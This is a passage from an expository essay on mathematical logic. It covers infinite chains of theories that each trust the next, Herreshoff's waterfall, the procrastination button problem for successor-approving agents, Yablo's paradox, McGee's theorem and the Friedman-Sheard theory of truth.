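This escape does not work one level up, for Σ2 sentences, which have the form "for some n, every m passes a mechanical check". When the agents have unlimited search, L_i is the Σ2 sentence "for some later agent j, no number codes a proof of L_j in T_j". The original button proof assumes unlimited search, so it shows that no program can list a chain of Σ2-sound theories in which each proves the Σ2-soundness of the next. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* reports the corresponding result from proof theory, that there are no "simple" descending sequences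 for Σ2-soundness.

### Chains that no formula defines

The word "simple" matters because, if we allow chains that no formula of arithmetic defines, there are infinite chains of sound theories in which each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next.

The construction of such a chain starts with a computable ordering that has infinite descending sequences, none of which is hyperarithmetic. The hyperarithmetic sets include every set definable in arithmetic and many others, such as the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. Towsner and Walsh (2025), in *A classification of incompleteness statements*, call orderings without hyperarithmetic descending sequences pseudo-well-founded. Joseph Harrison studied them in 1968.

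Let the theory at each point of the ordering be PA plus the soundness schemas for the theories at all lower points. If some of these theories were unsound, there would be a lowest point with an unsound theory, because the set of such points is hyperarithmetic and the ordering has no hyperarithmetic descending sequence. But all theories below that point would be sound, so the axioms of the theory at that point would be true and the theory would be sound, a contradiction. Hence every theory is sound. Any infinite descending sequence of points therefore gives a chain in which each theory fully trusts the next and none proves anything false.

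The button proof fails here because the agents have no formula for "the theory of agent x". They therefore cannot express L_i or reason about what some later agent will do. I doubt this helps anyone build a machine, because a program that selected the successors would define the sequence, and no program can produce an infinite descending sequence in this ordering. The program would run out of theories after finitely many steps.

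Requiring a stronger form of trust rules out these chains too. In *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* (2018), Pakhomov and Walsh work in second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers. Their base theory, ACA_0, provides a set for every property definable without quantifying over sets. A Π11 sentence has the form "for every set X, ...", followed by a statement of arithmetic about X, and a theory is Π11-sound if all its Π11 theorems are true. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite sequence of Π11-sound extensions of ACA_0, definable or not, in which each theory proves the Π11-soundness of the next.

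Their proof replaces the button with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Call a chain good if its first theory is Π11-sound and every theory in it proves that the next is Π11-sound. Add to ACA_0 the axiom "a good chain exists", and reason in the resulting theory:

1. Let T_0, T_1, T_2, … be a good chain.
2. "Some set codes a chain that starts with T_1 and in which each theory proves the next one Π11-sound" is a true Σ11 sentence.
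3. Adding this sentence to T_0 causes no contradiction. Otherwise T_0 would prove its negation, which is a false Π11 sentence, and T_0 is Π11-sound.
4. T_0 also proves that T_1 is Π11-sound. So T_0 plus the sentence proves that a good chain exists, namely the one that starts with T_1.
5. There is therefore a consistent theory that extends ACA_0 and proves that a good chain exists, so "ACA_0 plus a good chain exists" is consistent.

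The theory has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and ACA_0 therefore proves that no good chain exists. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) describes this as a general method for deriving well-foundedness from incompleteness, one that Friedman had used earlier. Line 2 removes the need to define the chain. A chain of theories is a list of numbers, so a set can code it, and second-order arithmetic can assert that such a set exists without being able to define it.

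With Π11 trust, then, every true chain is finite, though some starting theories set no fixed limit on its length. Because there are no infinite descents, Pakhomov and Walsh can give every Π11-sound extension of ACA_0 a rank higher than the ranks of the theories it trusts. The ranks are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond the finite ones but still never descend forever. A theory of rank 7 allows at most seven handovers. An agent whose theory has rank ω, the first infinite ordinal, can choose a successor of any finite rank, such as a million or a billion, and that rank then limits the number of handovers left. Repeating Π11 reflection α times over ACA_0 gives a theory of rank exactly α, so theories with very high ranks are easy to describe.

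Later work reaches the same conclusion in other settings. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) assigns each theory an ordinal that measures its strength and shows that each theory in the chain has a smaller ordinal than the one before it. The proof also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list, over a slightly stronger base than ACA_0. *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory* (2023) proves an analogue for extensions of a weak set theory.

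### How a theory describes its successor

All these results concern theories whose axioms are defined in a particular way. Hamkins (2025), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, stresses that the meaning of "T is consistent" depends on that definition. Two definitions can pick out exactly the same sentences and still give consistency statements that are not equivalent. He uses this to challenge the view that infinite descents occur only among contrived theories. One of his examples is a "cautious" enumeration of ZFC, which lists the usual axioms but responds to any unsoundness found along the way.

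Whether these theories are natural matters less to an agent's designer than to a philosopher of mathematics, since a contrived theory can still be true. But how each theory describes the next matters a great deal. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* asks about chains with stronger kinds of trust and notes that it is then unclear what it means for a theory to prove something "of the next". A theory might refer to its successor by a fixed code number or by its place in the sequence. Unless it can prove that both descriptions refer to the same theory, trust under one need not carry over to the other.

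The way a theory's axioms are defined can even make self-trust possible. Towsner and Walsh consider eight combinations of how sound a theory is, how complex the definition of its axioms is, and which kind of soundness it must prove about itself. Some theories can prove the required soundness in six of these combinations, but no sufficiently strong theory can in the other two.

Their simplest example starts with a strong, sound theory U and defines T to have the same axioms as U if U is Π11-sound, and no axioms otherwise. Since U is sound, T has the same axioms as U. But T can prove its own Π11-soundness by cases. If U is Π11-sound, then T has U's axioms and is Π11-sound too. If U isn't, then T has no axioms and proves only truths of logic, so it is still Π11-sound. No contradiction follows, because Gödel's theorem applies only to theories with a mechanical test for their axioms, and the definition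 of T doesn't give one. A proof-based agent needs such a test too. Under this definition, its verifier could not accept any axiom of T without first settling whether U is Π11-sound.

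## A chain of theories that is consistent but false

Marcello Herreshoff's waterfall, from the 2013 draft on tiling agents, is an infinite chain of theories in which each one trusts the next and a program can list every theory's axioms. By the Procrastination Theorem, each theory in the chain must prove something false about the ordinary natural numbers. The construction is explicit enough to identify the false theorem and show what agents that rely on it would do.

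### Shifting proofs along the naive chain

In the simplest attempt at such a chain, T_n is PA plus the soundness schema for T_{n+1}:

if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x), for every number x.

A Löbian argument has already shown that these theories are inconsistent. A second argument makes the reason easier to see. The definitions of the theories differ only in the number n. So take any proof in T_0 and add 1 to every index in it, so that "T_1" becomes "T_2", "T_2" becomes "T_3", and so on. T_0's trust axioms turn into T_1's trust axioms, and the result is a proof in T_1. If the old proof ended in 0 = 1, so does the new one, because 0 = 1 contains no index. T_0 can reason about this shift:

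1. If T_0 proves 0 = 1, then T_1 proves 0 = 1, by the shift.
2. If T_1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, by T_0's trust in T_1.
3. But 0 is not 1, so T_0 does not prove 0 = 1.

T_0 has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

"Add 1 to every index" is a little loose, because the indices are ordinary numbers inside formulas of arithmetic, and PA proves many things about 5 that are false of 6. The step is made rigorous by the uniqueness theorem that Stiennon wrote up, which shows that PA proves any two chains satisfying such a definition agree. If we delete T_0 and renumber the rest so that the old T_1 comes first, the new chain still satisfies the naive definition. PA therefore proves that T_0 and T_1 have the same theorems, and since T_0 trusts T_1, T_0 trusts itself.

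Stiennon also points out that one could repeat a single self-trusting theory forever. That sequence satisfies the naive definition too, so it is the naive chain. A designer who uses the naive chain to avoid self-trust therefore ends up with infinitely many copies of one self-trusting theory.

### A guard on each theory's trust

Herreshoff's repair makes the theories differ in a way that blocks the shift. T_n is now PA plus the following axiom for every formula φ:

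if ψ(n), then: if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x), for every number x.

The guard ψ(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. Herreshoff chose this condition, which is unrelated to the agents' goals, because, if ZF is consistent, PA can prove it for each number separately but not for all numbers together.

Fallenstein notes that for any particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by mechanical checking. The check decodes n and goes through the lines to confirm that they are not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. So T_n proves ψ(n), which was the condition on its trust in T_{n+1}, and therefore trusts T_{n+1} unconditionally.

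The statement "ψ(n) for every n", however, means that ZF is consistent. If PA proved it, ZF would prove it too, because ZF proves everything about numbers that PA proves. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent.

If we shift this chain as before, by deleting T_0 and renumbering, the first theory has the guard ψ(1) where the definition has ψ(0), the second has ψ(2) where it has ψ(1), and so on. For any finite part of the chain, checking the numbers involved is enough for PA to prove that this makes no difference. To prove it for the whole chain in this way, PA would have to prove that every ψ(n) has a proof, and it cannot do that either. The argument that T_0 and T_1 have the same theorems therefore fails.

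The repaired definition is as circular as the naive one, since each theory's axioms mention the next theory. It is still legitimate, because Stiennon's note covers every chain in which a program can compute each theory's extra axioms from its number, even when those axioms refer to what later theories prove. Exactly one chain satisfies the definition.

A chain "satisfies" the repaired definition, in the theorem's sense, only if PA proves that the chain fits the definition at every n. This rules out the chain of inconsistent theories, which was the only solution of the naive definition. That chain seems to fit the repaired definition at every ordinary n, because if T_{n+1} is inconsistent and T_n trusts it, then T_n is inconsistent too. But for PA to prove that the chain fits at every n, it would again have to prove that every ψ(n) has a proof, which it cannot do.

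### The first bad line

Ruling out one bad solution doesn't show that the right one is consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proof uses a stronger theory, PA with a truth predicate. This is PA plus a new symbol, with axioms under which the symbol applies to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. (Tarski's theorem rules out a formula of arithmetic with this property, but not a new symbol.) The stronger theory can talk about false lines in a proof, and it can argue:

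1. Suppose T_0 proves 0 = 1. The last line of the proof is false, so the proof has a first false line.
2. The axioms of PA are true, and the rules of logic lead from true lines only to true lines. So the first false line is one of T_0's guarded trust axioms.
3. Such an axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and T_1 proves some false sentence.
4. T_1's proof of that sentence also has a first false line, so ψ(1) is true and T_2 proves a false sentence. The same goes for T_2, T_3 and every later theory.
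5. So ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

PA with a truth predicate therefore proves "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose that T_0 were inconsistent. Some ordinary number would code the contradiction, and PA with a truth predicate could prove that it does, and so prove that ZF is consistent. But ZF proves every sentence of arithmetic that PA with a truth predicate proves, so ZF would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T_0 is too, and so are the other theories, because T_0 contains them all.

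A shorter proof shows more of the chain's structure. A comment under *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits it to Jacob Hilton and adapts it to a related chain, and Fallenstein's note uses a version of it. Work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let N be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The guard fails at N, so the extra axioms of T_N add nothing and T_N is just PA. T_{N−1} is then PA plus the soundness schema for PA, T_{N−2} is PA plus the soundness schema for T_{N−1}, and so on up to T_0, which is N steps above PA. ZF proves that all the theories in such a finite tower are sound. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent", and the proof ends as before.

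Seen this way, the repaired chain is the finite tower of theories that an agent can use to justify a limited number of rewrites. The smallest contradiction in ZF determines its height. If ZF is consistent, the tower has no bottom, so the agents never run out of theories. The theories also stay strong further down, since every one of them proves the soundness of PA, of PA plus that soundness schema, and of everything else that a fixed finite number of such steps can reach.

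According to the comment, ZF can also prove outright that the first theory is consistent. The proof has two cases. If ZF is inconsistent, the first theory is part of a finite tower and so is consistent. If ZF is consistent, the first theory is consistent by the proof above.

### An older chain of the same kind

Logicians had such a chain a quarter of a century before the tiling draft. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* credits the technique to Albert Visser, who built a computable sequence of consistent extensions of PA, each proving the soundness schema for the next. The paper's version of his proof starts from a theory weaker than PA and also uses ZF for the guard, which is the condition that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. If N were the first number to code a contradiction, no theory from T_N onward would trust its successor, whereas with Herreshoff's guard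 T_{N+1} might trust its successor again. The two guards have the same effect for the theories from T_0 to T_N.

*A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (Visser, 1988) is about logical theories, not machines. Logicians mostly study rising hierarchies, which start from accepted axioms and repeatedly add the statement that everything so far is sound. Such a hierarchy shows what someone who accepts the axioms is already committed to. A descending hierarchy, in Visser's words, rests "on presumption". T_0 includes the statement that T_1 is sound, T_1 includes the same statement about T_2, and so on without end, so any reason the sequence gives for trusting one theory depends on a later one. Visser calls such theories "thoroughly ungrounded".

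*Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this with a parable. A mathematician insists that infinitely many people have proved a certain theorem, each in a slightly different way. The mathematician's own proof uses the fact that an advisor had proved the theorem, the advisor's proof uses the fact that an earlier advisor had proved it, and so on. According to the post, this cannot literally happen in a sound proof system, because each advisor would have to use a weaker system than the student, and the line would end after finitely many people. It does happen in Herreshoff's chain, because the theories are consistent but not sound.

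### Why every theory in the chain refutes ZF

The false theorem comes from supposing that the guards never fail. Let A be the sentence "ψ(n) for every n", which means that ZF is consistent.

1. Add A to every theory in the chain. All the guards now hold, so each enlarged theory trusts the next without any condition.
2. This is the naive chain again, with A as one more axiom. PA can prove that the trust continues all the way along it, so every enlarged theory is inconsistent.
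3. If adding A to T_0 produces a contradiction, then T_0 proves that A is false.
4. So T_0 proves that ψ(n) is false for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent.

Line 1 needs checking because T_0's axioms give it trust in T_1, not in T_1 plus A. If T_1 plus A proves φ, then T_1 alone proves "if A, then φ". Since T_0 trusts T_1, it can also prove "if A, then φ", so T_0 plus A can prove φ.

The same four lines work for every T_n. An agent using any theory in the chain is certain that standard set theory contains a contradiction, although it can also prove, for each specific number, that it does not encode one. The theories are therefore ω-inconsistent, like "PA plus the inconsistency of PA". That theory includes the falsehood as an axiom, whereas here the designer added only trust in the next theory, under a condition that in fact always holds.

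ZF proves that T_0 is consistent. The designers can therefore use set theory to show that the agent will never contradict itself, even though the agent will conclude that set theory is inconsistent.

Changing the guard changes which falsehood the chain proves. Fallenstein has a chain in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent, and remarks that T_0 can replace ZF in its guard. The same replacement works in Herreshoff's chain, but T_0 then proves that T_0 is inconsistent. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, which describes waterfalls as creating a kind of illusion of self-trust, uses the ZF guard for a chain of truth predicates, and the resulting theory is also unsound.

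A designer can't make the agent's mistake harmless by choosing a guard remote from practical life. The button problem shows that, whatever the guard is, the theories also prove something false about what the agents do.

### Pressing the button at a nonstandard time

Agent i uses T_i and follows the usual rule of pressing the button exactly when T_i does not prove L_i, the statement that some later agent presses. No agent ever presses, by the general argument for chains. In Herreshoff's chain, we can also work out when the press happens according to T_0.

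Suppose ψ(n) is true. Then T_n proves it by checking the number n, so T_n trusts T_{n+1}. With that trust, T_n proves L_n in the usual way, so agent n waits. PA can carry out this reasoning for all n at once, so it proves that agent n presses only if ψ(n) is false.

Now suppose that ψ(n) is false. Then T_n is just PA, with no trust in any successor. As with agents that all use PA, L_n implies that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove L_n unless it is inconsistent. T_0 proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that agent n presses in this case. Putting the two cases together, T_0 proves:

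agent n presses exactly when n codes a contradiction in ZF.

T_0 also proves that such an n exists, so it proves that the button gets pressed.

The same reasoning makes delay safe when there is a deadline. Here the first agent whose number codes a contradiction in ZF acts as the deadline, because it cannot trust its successor and so presses the button. But if ZF is consistent, no such agent exists, so the plan fails.

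In a model of T_0, a nonstandard number N is the first element that satisfies the formula "codes a contradiction in ZF", and agent N presses. This is what it means for an agent to act at a nonstandard time. N is larger than every ordinary number, so unlike a very distant date, it cannot be reached by waiting. After a million steps, N − 1,000,000 steps remain, and that number is also larger than every ordinary number.

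Suppose an observer watches the agents. At step 0, agent 0 proves that the button will be pressed. When asked about step 1, it proves that the button will not be pressed then, and it proves the same for step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. The observer waits a million steps and sees a million agents do nothing, as agent 0 predicted. Every prediction about a specific step comes true. The prediction that some agent will press the button is false, but there is no step at which the observer can say that it has failed.

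Agents with limited searches behave the same way here, because checking whether a number codes a proof in ZF is quick, so the proofs they need are short.

### Whether a belief that no observation refutes can do harm

One reader commenting on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously intuitively, and reports that the missing piece was the difference between being consistent and being sound on the natural numbers. A consistent theory can still prove false statements about the natural numbers, and this can be a problem for an agent that relies on the theory, even if those statements concern only things that nobody will ever see.

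Because T_0 is consistent, an agent that uses it calculates correctly, and all its Π1 theorems are true. The agent will also never be surprised. For example, a search for a contradiction in ZF among the first billion numbers will find none, and T_0 already proves this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that the agent's belief about ZF may therefore seem harmless.

They reply that the agent has wrong expectations about the world as well as about set theory. A program that goes through the numbers one by one and stops when it finds a contradiction in ZF will run forever, but the agent expects it to halt. The agent also expects its line of successors to end. According to T_0, some successor will have only PA and will be unable to approve another agent like itself, but in fact every successor can approve the next.

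Beliefs like these can affect what an agent does. Suppose it can have either one unit of money now or two units when the program halts, and it doesn't mind waiting. It will choose the two units and never receive anything. Or suppose it must decide whether to switch on a pump that will run until the program halts. It may switch the pump on because it can prove that the pump will stop, but the pump will run for as long as it has power. The agent can make the same mistake with any task it leaves to the last of its successors.

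The false belief can also distort the agent's choice of successor. An agent that uses PA cannot prove that a successor acting on proofs in ZF would be reliable, so it has no grounds to approve one. An agent that uses T_0 is worse off, because it proves that ZF proves every sentence, including those that recommend disastrous actions. It therefore has an apparently good reason to reject a successor whose theory is stronger than PA and, as far as anybody knows, sound.

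The false belief that the program halts does much less harm to an impatient agent. Suppose the bet on the program pays 1/(n+1) if the program halts at step n, and the alternative is a sure payoff of 1/100. T_0 proves that the program does not halt during the first 100 steps, so it proves that the bet pays less than 1/100, and the agent takes the sure payoff. The agent would also take any other sure payoff above zero, because the bet's reward shrinks towards zero with time and T_0 proves, for every ordinary number n, that the program does not halt within n steps. The false belief is harmful when the agent's goal depends on whether something happens and not on when, as in the button problem.

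One could also require a verifier to accept a delay only if it comes with a latest date for the press. This rule would exclude the waterfall's proofs. T_0 proves that someone will press the button, but for each ordinary number k it also proves that no one will press it before step k. Since T_0 is consistent, it cannot prove that the press will happen before any such step. The date has to be an actual numeral or the result of a calculation that someone has finished. A description is not enough, because T_0 proves that "the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF" picks out a definite number, and that a press occurs at that step. The rule has the same drawback as any deadline.

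Without such a demand, testing the agents will not reveal the problem, however long the test lasts. After a million steps, the waterfall's agents and a group of patient agents with a deadline at step two million will both have made only correct predictions about particular steps, and neither group will have pressed the button. But the patient agents can prove that the button will be pressed by step two million, while the waterfall's agents cannot prove that it will be pressed by any step whose number one could write down.

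## Yablo's sequence and theories of truth that fail the ordinary numbers

The waterfall's agents fail because each relies on a press further down an endless line. Philosophers of truth knew this pattern two decades before the tiling draft, in a form that involves neither agents nor proofs. Stephen Yablo's *Paradox without Self-Reference* (1993) describes an endless list of sentences, each of which says that all the later ones are untrue:

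S_1: for all k > 1, S_k is untrue.

S_2: for all k > 2, S_k is untrue.

S_3: for all k > 3, S_k is untrue.

And so on.

Yablo meant the list as a relative of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true if it isn't and untrue if it is. The liar refers to itself, and many philosophers thought that paradoxes of this kind always need such a circle. In Yablo's list, each sentence refers only to sentences further down, but the list still has no consistent assignment of truth values:

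1. Suppose that S_n is true. Then every later sentence is untrue, including S_{n+1}.
2. But every sentence after S_{n+1} is then untrue too. This is just what S_{n+1} says, so S_{n+1} is true, which contradicts line 1.
3. So S_n is untrue. This holds for every n, so the whole list is untrue.
4. But then every sentence after S_1 is untrue, so S_1 is true after all.

A finite list causes no contradiction. If it stops at S_100, then S_100 is true because there are no later sentences, and the other 99 are untrue. We can also keep the infinite list and require only that the first 100 sentences have the right truth values. We can do this by making S_101 true and all the others untrue. The first 100 are then correctly untrue, because a later sentence is true. But S_102 is wrongly untrue, because no later sentence is true. Choosing a later sentence to be the true one moves the error further down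 the list but never removes it.

### Pressing in place of truth

Yablo's sequence has a counterpart in which agents replace the sentences and pressing replaces truth. Each agent presses exactly if no later agent presses. If agent n presses, no later agent does, so agent n+1 must not press. But no agent after n+1 presses either, so the rule also requires agent n+1 to press. Therefore no agent can press, but then the rule requires every agent to press. No pattern of presses over the ordinary numbers satisfies the rule, although a finite row of agents can satisfy it if only the last one presses.

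The agents in the button problem follow a slightly different rule: each presses exactly if it has no proof that a later agent presses. This removes the contradiction, because whether an agent has a proof is a fact about its theory, so for any given theories the rule determines who presses. In an infinite chain in which each theory trusts the next, every agent has the proof, so every agent waits and the button is never pressed.

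The change of rule does not cause the delay by itself. If all the agents use PA, they all press, as Gödel's theorem guarantees. Logicians have studied this case in its own right, by replacing "true" with "provable in T" in Yablo's list. Leach-Krouse (2011), in *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness*, considers sentences Y_k, each of which says that T proves no later sentence in the list. T can show that each one is equivalent to T's consistency:

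1. If Y_k is true, there is a sentence that T doesn't prove, so T is consistent.
2. Conversely, suppose that T proves some later sentence Y_j. Then T proves that Y_{j+1} is unprovable.
3. Y_j implies Y_{j+1}, since anything said of all sentences after Y_j also holds of all sentences after Y_{j+1}. So T proves Y_{j+1}, and proves that it does. Together with line 2, this makes T inconsistent.
4. So if T is consistent, it proves no later sentence, and Y_k is true.

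Cieśliński and Urbaniak (2013), in *Gödelizing the Yablo Sequence*, report the same equivalence and show that it also holds when each sentence says that *some* later sentence is unprovable. L_i has this form when all the agents use T, so it too is equivalent to T's consistency. All the sentences in the infinite list are therefore equivalent to one another and to Gödel's sentence G, and an agent's position in the line makes no difference to what its theory can prove about later presses.

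A consistent T doesn't prove any of these sentences. To show that T doesn't refute them either, Leach-Krouse assumes that T proves no false Σ1 sentences, and some assumption of this kind is necessary. For example, the theory "PA plus the inconsistency of PA" is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that it proves every L_i, and hence that every agent waits, when in fact every agent presses. These agents make the opposite mistake to the waterfall's, since they press while being certain that no agent ever will.

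Leach-Krouse also considers a list in which each sentence says that T proves all the later ones. By Löb's theorem, T proves every sentence in the list. So if each agent presses exactly when its theory proves that all later agents press, they all press, and PA can prove this. As in the game of quitting and continuing, the conclusion is true partly because it can be proved.

### Truth principles taken one at a time

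If Yablo's list is contradictory, it may seem odd that the waterfall's theories, which fail in such a similar way, are consistent. Ketland (2005), in *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, explains the difference by distinguishing two ways of stating the conditions on the list. One can state them in a single sentence:

for every n, agent n presses exactly if no later agent presses.

PA becomes inconsistent if we add the single axiom "every agent presses exactly if no later agent presses", whatever "presses" means. If we instead add a separate axiom for each ordinary number, such as "agent 0 presses exactly if no later agent presses", the theory is consistent. It proves for each ordinary number that the agent with that number doesn't press, by the argument in lines 1 and 2 of Yablo's paradox. It also proves that some agent does press, so it is ω-inconsistent.

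Ketland proves its consistency with a nonstandard model of PA in which only agent b presses, where b is any nonstandard number. Each ordinary agent is right not to press, because agent b presses later. Agent b+1 breaks the rule by not pressing when no later agent presses, but no axiom covers agent b+1. The error that we could push down the list now lies beyond all the ordinary numbers, like the press that the waterfall's theories predict.

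The same distinction applies to truth. Gödel's method gives a formula Y(x) that PA, with a new symbol for truth, proves equivalent to "for every y > x, Y(y) is not true". Deriving a paradox also requires assuming that each Yablo sentence is true exactly if it holds. Assuming this for all numbers in one axiom gives a contradiction. Ketland shows that assuming it separately for each ordinary number ("Y(0) is true exactly if Y(0)", and so on) gives a consistent but ω-inconsistent theory. This theory proves nothing about arithmetic that PA doesn't already prove, so its only false theorems are about truth.

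A self-trusting theory and a waterfall differ in the same way. Line 3 of the informal paradox moves from separate cases to all of them at once, from "S_n is untrue", proved for each ordinary n, to "the whole list is untrue". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* notes that with only the separate axioms, this step requires the ω-rule, which infers "every n has property F" from the infinitely many premises "0 has F", "1 has F", "2 has F" and so on. No mechanical verifier could check such a proof line by line, because it would never reach the end of the premises. Godziszewski and Urbaniak's *Modal Quantifiers, Potential Infinity, and Yablo Sequences* (2022) observes that adding either the ω-rule or the single truth axiom turns the ω-inconsistency into a contradiction.

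Philosophers disagree about whether Yablo's list avoids circularity. Graham Priest argues that it doesn't, because all its sentences come from one formula, "no number greater than x satisfies this formula", and a finite reasoner can grasp the list only through such a formula. Roy Sorensen defends Yablo and offers a variant in which each student in an endless queue thinks that some student further back is thinking something untrue. Roy Cook replies to Priest that every formula of arithmetic is circular in this technical sense, so the circularity can't explain the paradox. He adds that infinitely long sentences yield a version without the circularity. A line of artificial agents fits Priest's description if one program generates them all. But forbidding each agent to reason about itself would not help, because the button agents need to reason only about later agents. *Yablo Without Gödel* (2017)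 derives the paradox without Gödel's method for self-reference, from a truth principle and two properties that any endless line of successors has: every item has a later one, and anything later than a later item is itself later.

### McGee's theorem

Ketland's theory makes assumptions about Yablo's sentences in particular. Vann McGee had already shown in 1985 that quite general assumptions about truth lead to the same failure. McGee's *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) considers a theory Γ that contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA without induction, and has a symbol for truth with the following properties:

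- If Γ proves φ, then Γ also proves "φ is true".
- If "if φ, then ψ" and φ are both true, then ψ is true.
- A sentence and its negation are never both true.
- If φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true, then "φ(n) for every n" is true.

Every such theory is ω-inconsistent. The list does not include "if φ is true, then φ", the counterpart of the soundness schema. A theory can therefore be ω-inconsistent without any axiom that lets it infer a sentence from that sentence's truth.

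The proof, which Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, sets out in a compact form, uses repeated applications of the truth symbol. Call φ "true at every level" if φ is true, "φ is true" is true, "'φ is true' is true" is true, and so on. Γ can argue:

1. By Gödel's method, there is a sentence γ that is equivalent to "γ is not true at every level".
2. Suppose that γ is true at every level. Then "γ is true", "'γ is true' is true" and so on are all true. By the property about "every n", the sentence "γ is true at every level" is true too.
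3. But γ itself is also true, and γ is equivalent to the negation of that sentence. So the negation is true.
4. A sentence and its negation can't both be true, so γ is not true at every level.
5. This is equivalent to γ, so γ follows.

Since Γ proves γ, it also proves "γ is true", "'γ is true' is true", and every later sentence in this series. But in line 4 it proved that some sentence in the series is not true, so Γ is ω-inconsistent.

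This becomes the button problem if we read "φ is true" as "φ holds one step later". "True at every level" then means "true at all later steps", and γ means that γ fails at some later step. If the agent at each step presses exactly when γ fails at that step, then γ means that some later agent presses. Each agent therefore presses exactly when no later agent does, which is Yablo's rule. By McGee's theorem, Γ proves "I don't press", "my successor doesn't press", "its successor doesn't press" and so on, and also proves that some later agent presses.

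On this reading, the assumptions are that whatever Γ proves will still hold at the next step, that the next step is free of contradictions and obeys the laws of logic, and that it contains the same numbers as this one. Although each assumption is plausible on its own, together they rule out the ordinary numbers.

The theorem does not apply to provability in PA, which lacks two of the four properties. PA cannot prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, since that would mean proving its own consistency. It also lacks the property about "every n". PA can prove that, for every n, it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If the property held, PA could then prove that it proves "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", which states PA's own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, which PA can formalise, PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which no sound theory does.

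Stern also derives McGee's theorem from Löb's. If we allow the ω-rule, "true at every level" has all the properties of provability that the proof of Löb's theorem requires. So whenever Γ proves "if φ is true at every level, then φ", it proves φ. Since no contradiction is true, Γ proves that 0 = 1 is not true at every level, and therefore proves "if 0 = 1 is true at every level, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem then implies that Γ proves 0 = 1. Stern concludes that McGee's result is a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Without the ω-rule, the argument does not reach a contradiction, and a theory of this kind can be consistent. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) adapts McGee's argument to a theory of probabilities that apply to sentences about probability.

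### A theory of truth that gets arithmetic right

In 1987, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published the best-known theory to which McGee's theorem applies. It adds to PA a truth symbol and axioms that reduce the truth of a complex sentence to the truth of its parts. For example, "not φ" is true exactly if φ is not true, "φ and ψ" is true exactly if both are, and "φ(n) for every n" is true exactly if all its instances are. The theory also has two rules of inference. If φ is a theorem, then so is "φ is true", and if "φ is true" is a theorem, then so is φ.

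The theory satisfies all four of McGee's assumptions. It includes his rule from φ to "φ is true", its axiom for "not" rules out true contradictions, and its axioms for the connectives and for "every" supply the other two. The theory is therefore ω-inconsistent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, all of the theory's arithmetical theorems are correct.

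To see how this is possible, we can start with the ordinary numbers and label any collection of sentences "true". We then revise the labels repeatedly, each time labelling a sentence "true" exactly when it holds under the previous labels. A proof uses the theory's rules only finitely many times, so its conclusion holds after enough revisions. Different theorems may need different numbers of revisions, and no single number is enough for all of them. But arithmetical sentences don't mention truth, so changing the labels doesn't affect them, and every arithmetical theorem must therefore be true of the ordinary numbers.

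Cieśliński proves in *Yablo sequences in truth theories* that, in this theory, Yablo's sentences are all equivalent to one another and each is equivalent to the statement of its own untruth. The infinite sequence therefore reduces to a single liar sentence, much as the provability version reduces to Gödel's sentence. If the theory is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes any of Yablo's sentences. The theory's ω-inconsistency comes from McGee's γ.

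Unlike a waterfall, the Friedman-Sheard theory cannot mislead button agents into waiting forever if the agents are ordinary programs. In that case, "someone presses the button" is a sentence of arithmetic, and the theory proves it only if someone does, despite being ω-inconsistent. An agent whose task involved truth itself would not have this protection. If it were asked to find an untrue sentence in the series "γ", "γ is true", "'γ is true' is true" and so on, it would be certain that there is one, but it would prove every sentence it examined to be true.

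The Friedman-Sheard theory's arithmetic is correct, but the theory still doesn't overcome the Löbian obstacle. An agent that uses it can call each theorem true once it has the proof, but to approve a successor that uses the same theory, the agent would have to know in advance that every theorem is true. If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency.

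### Truth predicates without a lowest level

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by using a separate truth predicate for each level of language. The lowest predicate applies only to sentences that don't mention truth, the next also applies to sentences that use the lowest, and so on. This makes it impossible to write a sentence that means "This sentence is untrue." In 1989, Albert Visser, who had also built the early descending chain of theories, studied what happens if there is no lowest level.

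A theory of truth can have a sequence of truth predicates T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, where T_n applies to sentences that contain only truth predicates with numbers larger than n. The theory adds to PA, for each such sentence φ, the axiom "T_n applies to φ exactly if φ". Each predicate relies on the ones after it, as each theory does in a waterfall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory has no standard model.

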